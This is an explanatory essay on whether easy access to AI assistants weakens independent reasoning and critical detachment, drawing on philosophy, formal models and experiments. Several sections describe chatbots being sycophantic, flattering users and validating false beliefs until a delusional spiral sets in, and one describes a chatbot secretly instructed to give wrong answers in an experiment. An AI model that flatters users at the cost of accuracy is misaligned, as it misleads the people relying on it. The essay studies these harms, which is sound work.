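# Whether easy access to AI assistants crowds out independent reasoning and intellectual detachment

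## What crowding out would mean and how it could be shown

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, draft text, write code, do homework and talk over personal decisions, and usually get an answer within seconds at little or no cost. Some researchers worry that this ease crowds out thinking. Economists use the term "crowding out" for government borrowing that displaces private investment. Here it means that people rely on an easier substitute when they would otherwise have worked out a conclusion for themselves, or kept enough distance from a claim to test it before believing it.

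ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These counts measure access rather than dependence, since someone who only asks for one recipe in a week still counts as a weekly user.

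### Four separate claims

Suppose a student has written an essay in favour of a lower voting age and asks an assistant whether the argument is sound. The assistant praises the structure, calls the argument convincing and suggests one more example. She adds the example and hands in the essay.

Perhaps nothing went wrong. But the argument may have a gap that she would have noticed on a second reading, and she relied on the reply instead, which would be unchecked acceptance. A second worry is loss of unaided ability or willingness. After a year of such evenings, she may judge arguments less well in an exam hall, without the assistant, than she once did, or may no longer care to try. A third worry is persuasion and flattery. If she ends the conversation surer that sixteen-year-olds should vote, the cause may be a good argument, a bad one, or the pleasure of praise. The last worry is devotion,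 in which some users go much further than she does and come to treat an assistant as a guru or a god.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, though public argument often treats them as one. A programmer may read every line that an assistant writes and still, two years later, struggle to write a function from scratch. The student may accept a wrong verdict and lose no ability at all. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, similarly distinguish a failure of judgment in a single instance from "overdependence", a long-run habit of substituting the system's processing for one's own judgment and learning. They argue that each can contribute to the other, but either can arise alone.

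### Reliance and its failures

Independent reasoning means reaching or checking a conclusion by weighing the evidence oneself, with or without a tool. A student reasons independently if she asks an AI assistant for the three best objections to her essay and then decides which of them hold, but not if she copies a paragraph from a printed encyclopaedia without thinking about it.

Reliance is not a fault in itself. Patients rely on pharmacists, pilots rely on altimeters, and scientists may depend on other people more than anyone. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, a classic essay in the sociology of science, Merton (1942) treated scientists' debt to a common heritage as part of the scientific outlook and cited Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. Most of what any educated person knows depends on what philosophers call epistemic deference, which means believing something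 because a source judged more competent says so.

Cognitive offloading is also ordinary, and means handing a mental task to an external aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, while remaining in charge of the result. Bengio and colleagues include in their definition that offloading reduces a person's own engagement and so the ability to act with autonomy. The neutral definition is more useful here because whether offloading has these effects is one of the things in dispute. Cognitive surrender, a term from the researchers Shaw and Nave, means that the person is no longer in charge and adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of her own intuition and deliberation.

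Reliance on a source is good or bad depending on how well it matches the source's reliability. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants, especially when that output is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting good output. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, measuring one does not measure the other. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A student with a deadline, for example, may rely on an assistant that she does not much trust.

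In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure over-reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that counting how often users agree with an assistant cannot reveal over-reliance. In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers ten questions and gets eight right. Anna accepts the eight right answers and rejects the two wrong ones. Ben accepts six of the right answers and both wrong ones. Each accepts eight answers, so the total doesn't distinguish them. Only separate rates for right and wrong answers show the difference, since Anna accepts 100% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 75% of the right answers and 100% of the wrong ones.

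Carla accepts all ten without reading them and ends with eight right answers. If she would have got six right alone, her score has gone up. People can therefore over-rely on an assistant and still get better results, so a rise in assisted scores is not evidence that they are still thinking.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. If the assistant lists two weaknesses in the student's essay and overlooks a third, she may fix those two and stop looking for others.

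Deskilling, the loss of an existing ability through lack of practice, happens over a longer period. Researchers usually measure it by how well a person does the task after the tool is taken away. A common reply to worries about deskilling is that calculators eroded mental arithmetic without doing much harm. Ibrahim and colleagues answer that a calculator is highly reliable and replaces one narrow skill, whereas language models are not yet reliably correct and affect critical reasoning, writing and judgment together. The point about reliability weakens as models improve, but the point about breadth still holds, because a person who has lost the ability to judge arguments is also less able to decide when to believe an assistant.

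### Academic detachment

Academic detachment means keeping enough distance from a claim and its source to test the claim and give it up if it fails. Two of Merton's four norms of science describe this detachment. Under one of them, organised scepticism, scientists should temporarily suspend judgment and apply a "detached scrutiny of beliefs" using empirical and logical criteria. The norm covers every subject, including those usually treated with uncritical respect.

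In Merton's account of disinterestedness, scientists have the usual mixture of motives, but honest conduct is in their own interest because fellow experts can check their results. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are unusually selfless, so he treated detachment as partly a property of an institution. He expected more abuse where experts deal with a lay public that cannot check their work, because laypeople often cannot tell genuine scientific authority from false claims to it.

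A student alone with an assistant is closer to Merton's layperson than to his scientist. No rival checks the exchange for mistakes, so any scrutiny has to come from her or her teacher. The reply may also carry signs of expertise, such as citations and an assertive tone, which Ibrahim and colleagues list among the features that lead users to mistake polish for reliability.

Hillmert (2021) argues in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science* that social scientists have increasingly accepted Merton's norms without fully putting them into practice. A fair test of an assistant's effect would therefore compare people's detachment with the imperfect detachment they showed before they had one, rather than with Merton's ideal.

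Three further terms describe ways detachment can fail in conversation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Authority projection occurs when a user treats the assistant as a superior, such as a master, guru or deity, whose answers are final and require uncritical respect. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other until the user is confident of an outlandish belief. This can happen without authority projection, for example when the user regards the chatbot as a loyal assistant to his own genius.

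### What each kind of evidence can establish

Whether AI assistants crowd out independent reasoning depends on what people would have done without them. A student who used an assistant on her essay might otherwise have reread it herself, asked a friend, or gone to bed. The assistant displaced her own reasoning only if she would have reread the essay, and even then she may have spent the saved hour on harder thinking elsewhere. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the assistant, and the kinds of evidence differ mainly in how they make up for that.

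A model, whether mathematical or a careful verbal argument, starts from assumptions about users and assistants and derives what follows. It can show that a mechanism is possible, and sometimes that a harm could arise even among sensible people, but not whether the assumptions fit real users or how often the mechanism operates.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the assistant. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce was caused by the assistant. No other method supports a causal conclusion so directly. But the experiments are usually artificial. Participants spend an hour or so on a task the experimenter chose, with little at stake, and they are often new to the task. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experimental papers that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used novices. Experts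 may respond differently, for example when a lawyer gets advice about her own field.

Usage records, chiefly logs of conversations, capture what very large numbers of people do of their own accord, but they omit what happens outside the conversation. If a user accepts an answer and then checks it in a textbook, the log contains only the acceptance. Companies hold most of these records, and Bengio and colleagues count limited outside access among the main gaps in the evidence on human autonomy.

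Surveys and interviews can cover motives and feelings that logs don't record, and can include people who don't use assistants. But they depend on self-knowledge, and people who have stopped checking an assistant's answers may not have noticed. A survey taken at one moment also can't establish the direction of cause. If heavy users report less critical thinking, the assistant may have reduced it, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use assistants more. Bengio and colleagues raise the same problem for mental health, where existing vulnerability seems to lead to heavier use.

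Case reports describe one person or a few people in detail, often with transcripts and medical history. A sound report proves that something can happen and shows the order of events. It can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because doctors and journalists write up the striking cases. It can also seldom show that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

There is still much less evidence on AI than on older technology. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers, of which 21 concerned AI, and those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review covers only negative effects, and its main database search ended in August 2025, so it can't show the balance of harm and benefit and misses the newest work. One of its conclusions about digital technology in general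 is relevant to crowding out, namely that cognitive decline often seems to come from the activities a technology displaces and not from the technology directly.

### What would confirm or refute each claim

To test whether users accept an assistant's answers without checking them, a researcher needs questions with known answers, an assistant that gets some of them wrong, and a group that works without it. The claim holds if users accept wrong answers about as readily as right ones and do worse than the unaided group on the questions the assistant got wrong. It fails for that task if users reject most of the wrong answers and lose no accuracy. The unaided group is essential because a user who accepts an error she could never have caught has not given up any reasoning of her own. Accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove that a user failed to check it, since a careful reader can be fooled, so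 it also helps to measure time spent on the answer or sources opened.

Many questions people bring to assistants, such as whether to leave a job, have no agreed right answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect in these cases. Researchers could address this by randomly giving each person one of two opposite recommendations. If people with similar aims and circumstances mostly endorse whichever one they received, their own weighing of the reasons has little effect on their conclusions.

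Showing a loss of unaided ability requires testing people without the assistant. Researchers would test everyone first, have some people practise with an assistant and others without, and then compare how the two groups perform unassisted. Lower scores in the assisted group would support the claim, and equal scores would count against it. The first test distinguishes losing a skill from never having learned it, which is the more likely danger for students. A further test some weeks later distinguishes lasting loss from brief difficulty in adjusting to new working habits. Bengio and colleagues say the present evidence rarely allows this second distinction. Willingness to reason unaided needs a separate measure, such as how long people persist with a hard problem before giving up or asking for help.

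Persuasion is harder to judge, because a detached inquirer should change her mind when she meets a good argument. Researchers can test whether a conversation changed people's beliefs by recording those beliefs before and after it and comparing the change with that in a group that talked about something else. To test whether it weakened their detachment, researchers also need to compare the effects of sound and unsound content. Detachment has not suffered if beliefs change only with the quality of the evidence. It has if false claims persuade people as much as true ones, or if an assistant adjusted to flatter makes them more confident without giving them new evidence. A third group that reads the same arguments in print would show whether conversation adds anything.

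Devotion is different because the claim is only that some users fall into it. One well-documented case confirms that, and no average over thousands of contented users can refute it. The disputed questions are how often it happens and whether the assistant causes it. Measuring frequency requires counting cases among a known number of users. Showing cause requires evidence about timing, such as whether the beliefs came before the chatbot, and a comparison with similar people who do not use one. If devotees had held the same beliefs for years, or if such beliefs were no more common among users than among comparable non-users, the assistant would look more like a new object for an old tendency. Experiments can contribute little because no ethics board would let a researcher try to induce a delusion, and because cases may be too rare for a trial to detect. If one user in a million were affected,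 a trial with a thousand participants would almost certainly find no cases, while 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1,200.

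## Arguments and models: when deference is reasonable and how it goes wrong

The dispute over whether to think for oneself is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant made the best-known case for doing so in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He defined enlightenment as leaving behind self-inflicted immaturity, and immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. The immaturity is self-inflicted when a person has the understanding but lacks the resolve to use it. Kant gives the examples of relying on a book for understanding, on a pastor for conscience, and on a doctor to choose one's diet. He remarked that people who can pay for such help need not think.

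Kant blamed laziness and cowardice for this, not the book. His complaint doesn't apply to a patient who trusts a pharmacist because she can't work out drug interactions herself. It does apply to the student with the voting-age essay if she could have judged her own argument but found it easier not to. Kant also thought dependence reinforces itself, because guardians keep people in something like a child's walking frame and warn them against walking alone, so they never discover that they could manage after a few falls. He expected few individuals to break free on their own and put more hope in a public that can argue openly in print.

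John Locke worried about people who think a great deal and become certain for bad reasons. In the fourth edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1700), he added a chapter on "enthusiasm", which then meant a claim to private inspiration from God. He wrote that someone who loves truth holds no proposition with more assurance than its proofs warrant. Enthusiasts reason in a circle, because they take a belief for a revelation when they feel sure of it, and feel sure of it because they think it is a revelation. Locke pointed out that Saint Paul was just as confident when he persecuted Christians. He concluded that strength of conviction is no evidence of truth, and that a believer needs some sign from outside his own mind.

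Effort would cure the laziness that Kant described, but it offers little protection against the error that Locke described. A user who spends whole nights developing a theory with a chatbot may still mistake their growing confidence for evidence.

### The case for deference

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. If I have good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe a claim, I have good reason to believe it too, even though I don't have her evidence and might not understand it. Hardwig's main example is a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every number. A physicist who accepted only what she had checked herself could not take part in such research. A layperson who followed that rule everywhere would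 have cruder and less reliable beliefs than her neighbours.

In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends a preemption thesis, under which an authority's belief is a reason that replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. I may defer in this way when I judge conscientiously that the authority's belief is more likely to survive my own later reflection than a belief I work out alone. Deference thus begins with trust in oneself, and in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) Zagzebski makes conscientious self-reflection central to her theory. She also counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

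A track-record argument supports preemption. Suppose an adviser is right on 95 of every 100 yes-or-no questions, a layperson is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 questions, and the adviser will be right on 28.5 of those. If the layperson always follows the adviser, she scores 95. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, her score drops to 82.5.

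On these numbers, a layperson who replaces her own reasons with the adviser's opinion also ends up with less accurate confidence. The adviser is right 89% of the time when the two disagree and 98% when they agree, but she will be 95% confident in both cases. That is too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree. If she instead weighs both opinions by their actual reliability, she reaches the same verdicts with more accurate confidence. Defenders of preemption can answer that people rarely know how reliable they are. A layperson who wrongly believes that she is right 97% of the time will side with herself in every disagreement and be right only 70% of the time overall. Whether to replace one's own reasons or weigh them therefore depends largely on how well one knows one's own reliability.

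Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls Zagzebski's thesis a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results. One difficulty is that a person who replaces her own reasons with an authority's verdict may gain a true belief but lose her understanding of why it is true. This hardly matters when she needs a drug dose, but it may defeat the purpose of a student essay, which is to help her understand the argument.

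Hardwig's argument refutes any demand that people check everything for themselves, but Kant never made that demand. The argument doesn't address cases in which someone could judge for herself and doesn't bother. Locke's warning also still applies, but to trusting a source. Hardwig requires good reasons for thinking that the source has good reasons. A user who trusts an assistant because it writes fluently and she feels persuaded makes the enthusiast's mistake about the source instead of the claim. Deferring sensibly therefore still takes some independent reasoning, most of it about whom to believe.

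### Whether an AI can be an authority

The philosopher Rico Hauswald addressed this question in a 2025 article on artificial epistemic authorities. According to the summary in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), he holds that an AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because its relation to users resembles a human authority's relation to laypeople. It has more knowledge than they do, they can't follow how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it.

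Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that something that cannot take responsibility or be held accountable cannot be an epistemic authority. "Bullshit" is used in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for truth. Hauswald's answer in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* Reliability is the central issue, since people are right to believe a thermometer even though it has no concern for truth.

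But someone is responsible for a thermometer's accuracy. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where someone accepts responsibility for them. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a related problem for Hardwig's physicists. On the prevailing account, scientists who depend on work they can't inspect need to trust each other, not merely rely on each other, and such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario and colleagues, 2024) denies that an AI system's high predictive accuracy implies a duty to rely on it, and that such a system can have genuine expertise.

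Accountability matters in these arguments partly because it gives a layperson a reason to expect care. A scientist who invents data, as Merton stressed, risks exposure by rivals. Without accountability, a measured record of success can justify trust instead, as it does for a thermometer or a well-tested program that reads scans. But nobody answers to the student for the assistant's judgment of her essay, and nobody has measured how often its judgments of such essays are right. Hauswald's functional view seems sound for narrow, well-tested questions, but it gives much less support to deference on the open questions that people also bring to chatbots.

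Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities but rejects preemption for them. He worries that users will assume a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know, and that AI may shape so much of what people read that they can't recognise when it has misled them. He also objects that a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. This objection applies more to a program that labels scans than to a chatbot, which will give reasons at any length, though they may not be what produced the answer.

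Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. Alnasser and colleagues found a more mixed picture in 32,340 replies from 14 language models to scripted challenges. When challenged on health advice, the models deferred to another authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of replies. Across all tasks, they validated the user in 85% of replies but kept their original claim in 65%, and 59% of apologies accompanied an unchanged claim. Warning signs therefore exist, but a user may have to object before she sees them, and a courteous tone is little evidence that the assistant has revised anything.

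In place of preemption Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, in which an AI's output counts as one reason among the user's others. She should withhold or revisit her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

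Otherwise she defers. The student's question about her essay probably meets the first condition, and a known tendency to flatter would meet the second. Lange concedes that the view is demanding in practice. Someone who can recognise a conflicting authority or a domain mismatch already knows a fair amount about the subject.

### The extended-mind reply

Some philosophers would reject the contrast between a person's own reasoning and a tool's. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the address is among his beliefs even before he looks it up. By this reasoning, testing people without their AI assistants would be like testing mathematicians without paper.

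The reply is persuasive about memory and arithmetic. But Clark and Chalmers also noted that Otto had previously consciously endorsed each entry in his notebook, and that it was there for that reason, though they left open whether belief requires this. An assistant's answer has no such history, because the user sees the claim and its supposed justification together for the first time, in someone else's words.

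In the position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that people have always thought with tools, and they propose treating AI as part of the user's own mind. But they think generative AI differs from earlier tools because it does the explaining and evaluating itself. They see the danger as "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over judgment without deciding what they will still do themselves. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory, which adds AI as a third system beside intuition and deliberation, also allows for people surrendering their judgment to AI. Even if AI counts as part of the user's mind, either the person or the AI still has to catch errors.

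### When checking pays

Catching errors takes time, so even a conscientious user can't check everything. A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates her problem. She checks an answer only if

p · d · L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that checking repairs the error, L the loss from leaving it in place, and c the cost of checking. Let d be 0.5, L be 100 and c be 2. With an assistant that is wrong one time in five (p = 0.2), checking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, well above its cost. With an assistant that is wrong one time in fifty (p = 0.02), it is worth only 1, and she should skip it. The break-even point is an error rate of 4%.

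A better tool is therefore enough to make checking look wasteful, even if the user isn't lazy. She is also better off, because her expected loss per answer falls from 12 with the weaker assistant (10 from errors that survived her checks, plus 2 for checking) to 2 with the better one.

The rule also shows where the track-record argument applies. A user whose own judgment is shaky should defer to a source that is nearly always right, because when she checks its answers she sometimes "corrects" one that was right. Suppose she does this to 2% of right answers, at the same loss of 100. With the better assistant, she loses an average of 1.96 per answer through these mistakes and gains only 1 by catching errors, so checking would lower her accuracy even if it took no time. With the weaker assistant, she loses 1.6 and gains 10, so checking raises her accuracy.

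So far d has stayed fixed. If the ability to spot errors fades with disuse, following the rule can be right for each answer and still leave the user worse off over a year. Suppose she receives fifty easy answers, with p at 0.02, and then moves to harder work where p is 0.2. None of the easy answers is worth checking on its own, so she skips all fifty checks, and d falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Checking a hard answer is now worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, which no longer exceeds the effort of checking, so she skips those checks as well and loses an average of 20 on each answer. Had she kept her skill, she would have lost 12 on each, or 80 less over ten hard answers. Checking the fifty easy answers for practice would have lost her only 50 on balance, so the practice would have been worthwhile.

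This conclusion depends on both her skill fading and hard questions returning. If the assistant's error rate stays at 2% on everything she will ever ask, practice is wasted effort and losing the ability does no harm on these numbers. The argument for staying in practice is strongest where a tool's reliability is uneven and the user can't easily tell which questions are hard.

The problem is worse than the arithmetic implies, for two reasons. First, the user has to estimate p, and if she has stopped checking, she will find no mistakes and her experience will seem to confirm that there are none. Second, a better assistant's remaining errors are likely to be the subtle ones. If so, d falls as p does, even for a user who has lost no skill.

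### Flattery and the careful reasoner

A sycophantic assistant's errors favour what the user already believes, whereas the checking rule assumes that errors are unrelated to the user. Suppose a man gives a probability of 0.1 to having found a flaw in accepted physics. He puts the idea to an assistant six times in different words, it agrees each time, and he treats each agreement as doubling the odds. His odds start at 1 to 9, and six doublings bring them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 0.88.

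His arithmetic was correct, but he was wrong about the assistant. Doubling the odds with each reply would be right if the assistant agreed with true ideas twice as often as with false ones, and if each reply were a fresh judgment. If all six replies repeat one judgment, he should double the odds only once, which raises the probability to about 0.18. If the assistant agrees regardless of merit, its replies are no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.1.

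Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a formal model of this process. A Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, and an ideal one never makes a slip in doing so. In their example the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts undecided at 50%. In the model they are in fact safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

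1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. With a probability called π, it gives a sycophantic reply, which means the claim that most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it honestly.
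4. The user revises her belief. In the first version of the model she assumes that every reply is an honest, random pick.

Each reported headline multiplies her odds by 1.5, up or down, since 3/5 is one and a half times 2/5. To go from undecided to 99% sure of the falsehood, she must hear at least twelve more misleading headlines than correct ones. With an honest chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations because most headlines point the right way. With a sycophantic chatbot, if she happens to voice a doubt about vaccines in the first round and gets a flattering reply, her belief that they are dangerous rises to 60%. That makes her more likely to voice the doubt again and get another confirmation. Her belief drifts because her remarks and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other, even though the chatbot is not trying to convince her of anything.

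Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point. The rate of spirals was significantly above the honest baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and rose to one half when all were. To separate the effect of flattery from that of error, they also simulated a chatbot that made up headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every level.

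One remedy they tested was to stop the chatbot from saying anything false, while still letting it choose which true headline to report. The spirals became rarer but did not vanish. When vaccines are safe, a headline picked impartially is misleading 40% of the time, but the chance that at least one of two headlines is misleading is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. So when the user voices the false view, a flattering but truthful chatbot can usually find a real headline to support it.

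The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may flatter her. She doesn't know how often it does, so she has to infer both its sycophancy and the truth about vaccines from its replies. The warning lowered the rate much further. The rate stayed significantly above the honest baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, then declined at higher levels because constant flattery is easy to detect. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% sycophantic replies for a range of leading models, but treat these only as a rough guide.

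They then combined the remedies. The warned user was again at lower risk than the unwarned one, but her risk exceeded the baseline once a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. The warned user was more vulnerable to the truthful flatterer than to the lying one, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Two users in documented spirals also came to suspect flattery but continued anyway.

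The unwarned user calculates perfectly but from a false picture of the chatbot, so many readers would not call her ideal. The warned user is the better test, and probability theory limits her risk. If she starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot works, as she does in the simulation, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. Flattery can change her risk only within that limit. This is reassuring for a single careful user but less so for a product with a billion users, as Chandra and colleagues point out.

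These rates are not estimates of how often real people spiral. Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrary but plausible-seeming values for the strength of the evidence, the number of rounds and the starting belief. They report that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern between conditions. Their simulated user also hears only from the chatbot, while real users have friends and newspapers, and most stop well before the hundredth exchange. But real users also make reasoning mistakes that the simulated user does not. The model does show that a spiral can happen without laziness or bad logic, which counts against treating every victim as a careless thinker.

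### How sensible reliance could shrink shared knowledge

Relying on an assistant can also make sense for each user yet leave everyone worse off. In an invented town of 1,000 people, an hour of study takes each person 5 units of effort and brings her 8 units of benefit through better decisions. It also brings each neighbour 0.01, because she answers questions and writes down what she has learned. When everyone studies, each person gains 3 from her own work, after subtracting the effort, and about 10 from other people's, for a total of about 13. Suppose an assistant then offers everyone advice worth 6 that takes no effort to get. Study now adds only 2 more and still takes 5, so each person sensibly stops. But when everyone stops, the 10 from neighbours disappears, and each person is left with 6 instead of 13.

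*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), an economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed, develops this idea into a model that runs over many generations. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which is common to everyone, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. For an investor, how shares and bonds work is general knowledge, and how much risk she can bear is context-specific. Learning produces both kinds at once, but each learner adds so little to general knowledge that she ignores this contribution when deciding how hard to work. The AI in the model is agentic, which in the paper means that it gives personal recommendations. It supplies context-specific knowledge and, in the basic version, no general knowledge.

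General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and new financial products appear. Its stock therefore changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

Here X is the precision of general knowledge now, X′ is its precision in the next period, e is the effort each person puts into learning, I is the size of the community that pools its findings, λ is how much a unit of effort reveals, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. A more accurate AI gives people good personal advice, so e falls, which lowers X′. Less general knowledge then makes personal learning less useful. For example, an investor gains little from knowing her appetite for risk if she doesn't understand what a bond is. Effort therefore falls again in the next generation.

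Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people reduce their effort to learn when the reward for learning falls. Acemoglu and colleagues find the dividing line at an elasticity of 4, which means that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by 4%. Knowledge settles at a lower level if the elasticity is below 4, but if it is above 4, a society that starts with too little knowledge eventually loses all of it. At an elasticity of 8, for example, halving an already very small stock of knowledge reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter, but reduces the effort people actually make to a sixteenth. When the elasticity is above 4, knowledge also collapses from any starting point if AI is accurate enough, and personal advice then becomes worthless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

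Welfare in the model generally peaks at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, which leads to an unusual policy proposal. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the research centre that issued the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A government that did this would knowingly give people worse medical or financial advice now, so the case for the proposal depends heavily on its assumptions.

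The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. When they extend the model to let AI generate knowledge without human effort, some general knowledge survives even in the worst outcome. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all alike and live for one period, so no older generation overlaps with the young. Robbins argues that including an older generation would change the main results about stability.

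The more modest remedy, improving how people share what they learn, raises welfare in the model without any trade-off. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, also prefers this remedy and says catastrophe is not guaranteed. The design of the sharing also seems to matter. Using a companion model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that AI systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, whereas replacing them with a single global system makes it worse on at least one subject.

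The real-world evidence so far is more about activity than knowledge. Kallel cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. Some of the missing posts may have been routine questions whose answers were already public, and losing those would do little harm. Neither decline reveals the elasticity on which the collapse depends, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is in any actual field. It can still help identify which fields to examine first, such as amateur programming, which has no compulsory training. Medicine requires years of training, which keeps effort up however capable the tools are, so the Stone Center expects erosion there but not collapse.

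## Experiments on accepting wrong answers from an assistant

Psychologists were studying uncritical reliance on machines long before chatbots. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka investigated how people use automated aids in simulated cockpits. They used the term automation bias for errors in which people followed an aid's wrong advice or missed a problem it hadn't flagged. In a later study with Mark Burdick (2000), they found that people made fewer of these errors when the experimenters held them accountable for accuracy. In the review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked the bias to complacency, or monitoring a system less closely as trust in it grows. They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices.

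The cockpit aids gave alarms or brief recommendations about one narrow task, whereas a chatbot will answer almost any question and explain its answer. The explanation could help a user spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Several experiments have tested which happens by giving people an assistant designed to give some wrong answers.

### A chatbot with hidden errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint by two Wharton School researchers, reports the experiments behind the term "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave preregistered three studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before running the experiments. The pooled data, including a small extra online sample, cover 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each of which is one person's attempt at one puzzle.

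The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer that a little thought will correct. *The friendship paradox* (2026), an unrelated experiment, used a typical example: if a farmer owns 15 sheep and all but eight die, how many remain? Many people subtract and answer seven, but the correct answer is eight. Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles of this type, reworded to make them less recognisable.

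A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

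Many of the wrong answers counted in the 79.8% figure are ones that people would have given without the assistant. The unaided group got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and having a faulty assistant raised that to 68.5%, an increase of 14.3 points. Participants consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If having the assistant made no difference when they didn't consult it, its wrong advice replaced a right answer in about 27% of the cases where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is a large effect, but it accounts for only about a third of the wrong answers they accepted.

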